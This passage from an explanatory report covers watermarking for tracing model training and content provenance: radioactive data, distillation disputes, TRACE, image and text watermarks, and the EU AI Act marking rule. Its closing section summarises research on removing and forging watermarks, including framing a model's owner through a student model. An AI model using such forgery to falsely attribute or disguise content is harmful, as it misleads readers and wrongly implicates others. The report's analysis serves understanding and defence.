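If M is the number of decoys, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{M+1}$$

A student that never trained on the watermarked text is no more likely to match the real key than any decoy, so the real key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds because the owner draws the key at random, as with the secret directions in the 2020 image method. With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

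The test mostly missed students that had failed to learn the mathematics. For one such model, Gemma-2-2B, the 2024 test with a one-token window did much better, detecting 88% of students against 7%. A student that learned little from its teacher concerns the teacher's owner less, but running both tests would be sensible.

More importantly, the new test did no better than chance with a three-token window when 10% or less of the training text was watermarked. The 2024 experiments had reached a p-value of 10⁻⁵ at 10%, but with a shorter window, far more text and more thorough fine-tuning. Detection also depended on the subject. Chang and colleagues could usually identify student models trained on mathematics with questions about similar mathematics, but hardly ever with questions about code or everyday conversation. A negative result therefore applies only to the subject tested.

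The trace survived mild compression of the student model and further training by reinforcement learning. Continued fine-tuning on clean text weakened it, sometimes until detection was no better than chance. A white-box test on the original training texts still detected the watermark in most of those students, so their parameters retained the trace even after it had faded from their answers.

### Disputes over distillation

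Model makers could use these tests to detect whether other companies have trained on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies, including those three. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice.

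Anthropic identified the companies from their IP addresses, request metadata and other signs of who was behind the accounts, in some cases with help from industry partners. This evidence can show who collected the answers, but it is weaker at showing whether they trained a model on them, because a company could in principle collect millions of answers only for testing. A watermark test would help show whether the model was trained on the answers, and the tester would have white-box access if the company had published the model's weights.

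This detection method could not have settled the February dispute, because a model maker can trace only text that it watermarked in advance. Anthropic did not announce until August, in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), that future Claude models would watermark their text.

A positive result would show that Alice's watermarked text influenced Bob's model, but it would not prove misconduct. Bob may have scraped the text from websites where Alice's customers had posted it, or he may have paid people to write examples and they used her chatbot without telling him. Alice would need account records or similar evidence to show that he took the text from her service.

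### Tracing a model trained only on scores

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. None of the tests so far covers this case. A student model trained this way generates every answer itself and receives only a number in return, so its training includes no watermarked text.

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the scores that a grader gives a student model's answers. The grader's owner registers a set of arbitrary preferences, such as double quotation marks over single ones, or one standard way of solving a programming problem over another. When an answer is good enough and shows one of these features, the grader adds or subtracts up to 5 points out of 100. The student gradually drifts towards the favoured choices. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it new questions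 and counts how often its correct answers follow the registered preferences.

The test identified all eight marked models and flagged none of 40 unmarked models from other families. Its statistical basis is weaker than that of a text watermark, though. The experiments used only four preferences at a time, which allows just 16 combinations, and an unmarked model may share some of the preferences by chance. Li and colleagues therefore compared each suspect with 100 reference models trained without the marked scores. The resulting p-value can't fall below 1 in 101, and it is valid only if the suspect would resemble the reference models had it not been trained on the marked scores. An owner who knows little about how a rival built its model will find this hard to establish. The mark remained detectable after ordinary further training, but training designed to remove it erased most of it.

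### Authors who watermark their own texts

Authors and publishers can use the same effect without running a chatbot. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called TRACE, in which the owner of a set of texts has a language model reword each one while applying a watermark, and publishes only the reworded versions. If the owner later suspects that a model was trained on them, she asks it the questions from her dataset and scores the answers for signs of the watermark. She needs only black-box access to the model.

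Zhang and colleagues score only the positions where the next word was most uncertain. A watermark rarely changes a word that the model was sure to write, so the student learns little from it there, and scoring those positions would mostly add noise. On a set of medical questions, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² for a small Llama model, but only 0.05 for the Phi-3 model. The trace also survived further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples, though one p-value rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶.

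The checks on clean models leave some doubt about the accuracy of these figures. Twelve tests of clean models produced no false alarms, and the lowest p-value was 0.10. But five of the p-values rounded to 1.00, which would be almost impossible by chance if they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for clean models should be. One possible cause is repeated phrases, because the published procedure has no de-duplication step. Repetition can push a clean model's score too far in either direction, so the true rate of false alarms could be higher than the p-values suggest. Repetition is unlikely to explain results as extreme as 10⁻¹⁷², but it might matter for a borderline one.

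TRACE suits some data owners much better than others. A company that sells practice questions may not mind having a language model reword them, but a novelist almost certainly would mind having a book reworded. The book would also be a tiny part of the text used to train a large model from scratch, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on data of which at least half was watermarked. TRACE is a plausible way to catch a developer who fine-tunes a model on a specialised dataset without permission, but the experiments give no evidence that it would detect a single book among trillions of words.

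## Watermarking generated images and text to identify their source

Tests for content provenance examine a single image or passage of text, whereas every test described so far examines a model. The watermark therefore has to be strong enough to detect in that one item. Sablayrolles worked on this problem for images in 2021, a year after the radioactive data paper.

### The 2021 image watermark

In *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) hide a mark in an image by changing its pixels slightly until its features point in a secret direction. They compute the features with a network they trained without labels using DINO, a method that trains a network to produce the same features for different crops and recoloured versions of a photograph. The features, and any mark hidden in them, therefore change little when someone crops or recolours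 the image. Features from a network trained to classify images are less suited to hiding a mark, because such a network tends to discard information that doesn't help it tell classes apart.

The owner's key is a random direction a in a feature space with 2,048 dimensions. An image counts as marked if its features x lie within an angle θ of the line through a:

$$(x \cdot a)^2 > \lVert x \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta$$

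The points that satisfy this form a double cone around the line. If the owner drew the key at random, the probability that an unmarked image falls inside the cone is exactly

$$1 - I_{\cos^2\theta}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)$$

where d is the number of dimensions and I is the same beta function as in the 2020 test. The owner chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the formula gives the angle. For a rate of one in a million, θ is about 84 degrees. A cone that wide might seem to catch almost everything, but in 2,048 dimensions a random direction is typically within a degree or two of perpendicular to a. When Fernandez and colleagues ran the detector at this setting on unmarked photographs, it flagged none of 100,000 pictures from one collection and one of the 1.28 million in ImageNet, about what the formula predicts.

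Marking an image takes 100 small adjustments to its pixels. Before each one, the software applies a random edit, such as a rotation, crop or blur, and calculates which pixel changes would push the edited copy's features further into the cone. It also penalises visible changes and caps the typical change at about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. Most of the changes go in textured areas, where people are least likely to notice them.

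The owner can also hide a message by choosing several perpendicular directions, one for each bit. A bit is 1 if the features point along its direction and 0 if they point away from it. Thirty bits allow just over a billion messages, enough to give each user of a large service a different one. The table shows how both versions performed on 1,000 photographs, with the yes-or-no detector set to a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

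| Edit | Yes-or-no marks detected | Wrong bits in 30-bit messages | Messages with any wrong bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Blur | 99% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Rotation by 25 degrees | 97% | 3.3% | 43% |
| Crop to half the area | 95% | 4.8% | 58% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 81% | 20.8% | 99% |
| Phone screenshot | 76% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Crop to a tenth of the area | 39% | 28.9% | 100% |

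The yes-or-no mark survives image changes much better than the message does. After a phone screenshot, the detector still found about three-quarters of the marks, but not one message survived intact. Error-correcting codes would help, but they would shorten the message. Training without labels also made the marks much easier to detect. With features from an ordinary classifier, the detector found only 4% of marks after blurring.

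People make all these edits for ordinary reasons. Fernandez and colleagues did not test the mark against anyone trying to remove it.

### Its relationship to radioactive data

The 2020 and 2021 methods both make small, gradient-guided changes to pixels to push an image's features in a random secret direction, and both derive an exact false-alarm rate from the geometry of random directions. But the 2020 test checks for that direction in someone else's network and can combine weak evidence from many classes. The 2021 test runs an image through the same network used to mark it, so it doesn't need to match feature spaces, but all the evidence has to come from that one image.

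Sablayrolles, Matthijs Douze and Hervé Jégou worked on both papers, but the 2021 paper doesn't cite the earlier one. It builds on work by Vedran Vukotić, Vivien Chappelier and Teddy Furon, who used gradient descent to push image features into a secret cone in 2018, two years before radioactive data. Furon is also a co-author of the 2021 paper. Watermarking researchers had been analysing cone-shaped detectors since at least 2008. The similar geometry of the two methods probably arose independently, although the three shared authors may well have carried ideas from one project to the other.

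Sablayrolles's personal influence is better documented. Pierre Fernandez, the 2021 paper's first author, thanks "Alexandre S.", almost certainly Sablayrolles, for introducing him to watermarking during an internship. The thanks appear in his doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). The thesis begins with the 2021 method as a way for online platforms to trace images that users upload. It then covers watermarks for image generators and cloned voices, followed by the 2024 study of radioactive language models.

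Fernandez published Stable Signature, a watermark for image generators, in 2023 with Furon, Jégou, Douze and Guillaume Couairon. Generators such as Stable Diffusion first compose a picture in a compressed form, which a decoder network then turns into pixels. The team fine-tuned the decoder so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden signature. Marking takes no extra time, and someone who downloads the model can't turn the watermark off by deleting a line of code. The team could identify more than 90% of generated images after cropping them to a tenth of their area, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

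Most of Stable Signature's mathematics comes from outside Sablayrolles's work. Its detector is based on HiDDeN, a 2018 system that trains one network to hide a message and another to read it. The 2021 paper treated HiDDeN as a competitor. Meta now publishes Meta Seal, a family of watermarking tools for images, video, audio and text that includes TextSeal. Its image and video tools also train the hiding and reading networks together. Sablayrolles is therefore connected to these tools more through a colleague he trained and a problem they both worked on than through the secret cone.

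Claude's text watermark has a different origin. Anthropic describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces the approach to Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them, using a secret key to decide each match. Google DeepMind tested it on some of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

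### The EU's marking rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that marks its output but offers no means of detection does not comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

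Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit.

The Commission reads the rule as excluding source code, very short output such as single words and captions, and messages that only machines read. Standard editing is also exempt, and the Commission's examples are grammar correction, light polishing and translation. Summaries need a mark, and so do paraphrases that go beyond minor stylistic correction. The Commission also stresses that the marks concern how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

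Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), generally calls for two layers of marking on images, audio, video and text files. One is an imperceptible watermark, and the other is metadata, a note attached to the file, with a digital signature that exposes any later tampering. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, only the C2PA standard meets the code's criteria for signed metadata.

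Text copied out of a chat window can't carry metadata, so the code allows a watermark alone. It exempts very short text but calls for a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

As of 18 November, the European Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, whose recent papers list Sablayrolles as a contributor.

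The grace period for systems on the market before August ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) confirmed in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. In *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported that officials were still working on common technical standards for marking and detection. It described a Polish office that opened on 28 October as the first fully established national AI enforcement body in the EU. Companies can now be fined under the rule even though its technical details are unsettled and few national authorities may be ready to enforce it.

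Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. In early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before August. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Anthropic also attaches signed C2PA metadata to images and some other files that Claude creates.

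### What a detected mark shows

A watermark in a text shows that Claude was probably involved in producing it, but not who wrote it. Anthropic acknowledges that the test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If a press officer writes a statement in French and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every English word. This happens even though the Commission's guidelines exempt translations from marking. A newspaper would be wrong to take the watermark as proof that a machine had written the statement.

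Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised this concern in August, including for press releases that Claude had only cleaned up. Anthropic explained two days later that proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words to carry a detectable watermark. This explanation addresses the cleaned-up press release but not the translated one.

A mark doesn't settle legal questions about the content. In the Commission's example, a labelled deepfake may still infringe copyright, and Anthropic notes that its watermark doesn't affect who owns a text.

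A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. The text may come from a system that doesn't use watermarks, it may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or someone may have paraphrased it. Computer code and other predictable text carry only a weak watermark. A complete rewrite removes the watermark, although it is debatable whether the result still counts as AI-generated.

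Detection also depends on whoever holds the key. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some businesses. The code allows this restriction because text watermarks are less reliable and could mislead the public. An ordinary reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a product review can't test it for Claude's watermark, and many reviews are too short to need one under the code.

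Even with access, he would need a separate test for each company whose chatbot might have written the review, since the companies use different keys. If he ran 50 independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a review written by a person would have about a 5% chance of being flagged by at least one.

The Commission wants providers to move eventually to shared detectors that people can run on their own devices. These would help readers but also anyone trying to remove or forge a watermark, because they could privately check whether each attempt had worked. The code already requires providers to protect access to a detector where uncontrolled use could compromise the watermark.

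### Removal and forgery

Researchers have removed several kinds of image watermark without visibly ruining the picture. In 2024, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner reported an attack that works without knowledge of the watermarking method or access to its detector. It left even the most resistant watermark they tested detectable in only 43% of images. In the same year, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev also removed and forged several green-list text watermarks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%.

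Forgery does more damage than removal to anyone who relies on a positive result. A tester learns nothing from an image whose mark has been removed, but may dismiss a genuine photograph of a crime as AI-generated if someone has forged a mark on it. In 2025, Andreas Müller and colleagues showed that they could make real photographs test positive for one family of image-generator watermarks, using a single marked image as a reference.

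Radioactivity can also enable forgery. If a student model learns its teacher's watermark well enough, its text will pass the teacher's ordinary watermark test, as Chenchen Gu and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. Someone could use such a student to write abusive text and get the teacher's owner blamed for it.

Gu and colleagues also found that students needed far more training text to learn watermarks that barely alter the teacher's word probabilities, and that further training on ordinary text removed the learned watermarks. Claude's watermark is designed not to favour any word on average, so it is probably harder to forge by training a student on Claude's output. Most students trained on a mixture of texts would also carry too faint a trace of the watermark for a single passage to test positive. Still, a company's watermark is somewhat weaker evidence of a text's source once other models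 have trained on that company's output.

### Combining watermarks with signed metadata

The drafters of the EU code accept that no single technique is good enough for most content, so they combine watermarks with signed metadata, which fail in different circumstances. Taking a screenshot strips an image's metadata but often leaves its watermark detectable, as it did for 76% of images in the 2021 tests. Someone who can forge a company's watermark still can't forge its digital signature without the private key. Some camera makers also use C2PA, so a genuine photograph may have signed metadata from the camera that took it, which would be good evidence that an AI watermark on the photograph was forged.

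This is a sensible way to handle accidental loss, but it works less well against forgery. Suppose someone adds a forged watermark to a photograph that has no metadata. The missing signature doesn't show that the photograph is real, because AI-generated images also lose their metadata when people take screenshots of them or convert them to another format. Text copied from a chat window has no signed metadata to check alongside the watermark.

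A company could check a disputed text against a log of everything its system had written. If the text carried the company's watermark but did not appear in a complete log, forgery and later editing would both be plausible explanations. The code allows logging only as an optional supplement and requires limits on how long companies keep the records, because a complete log would contain a lot of private material.
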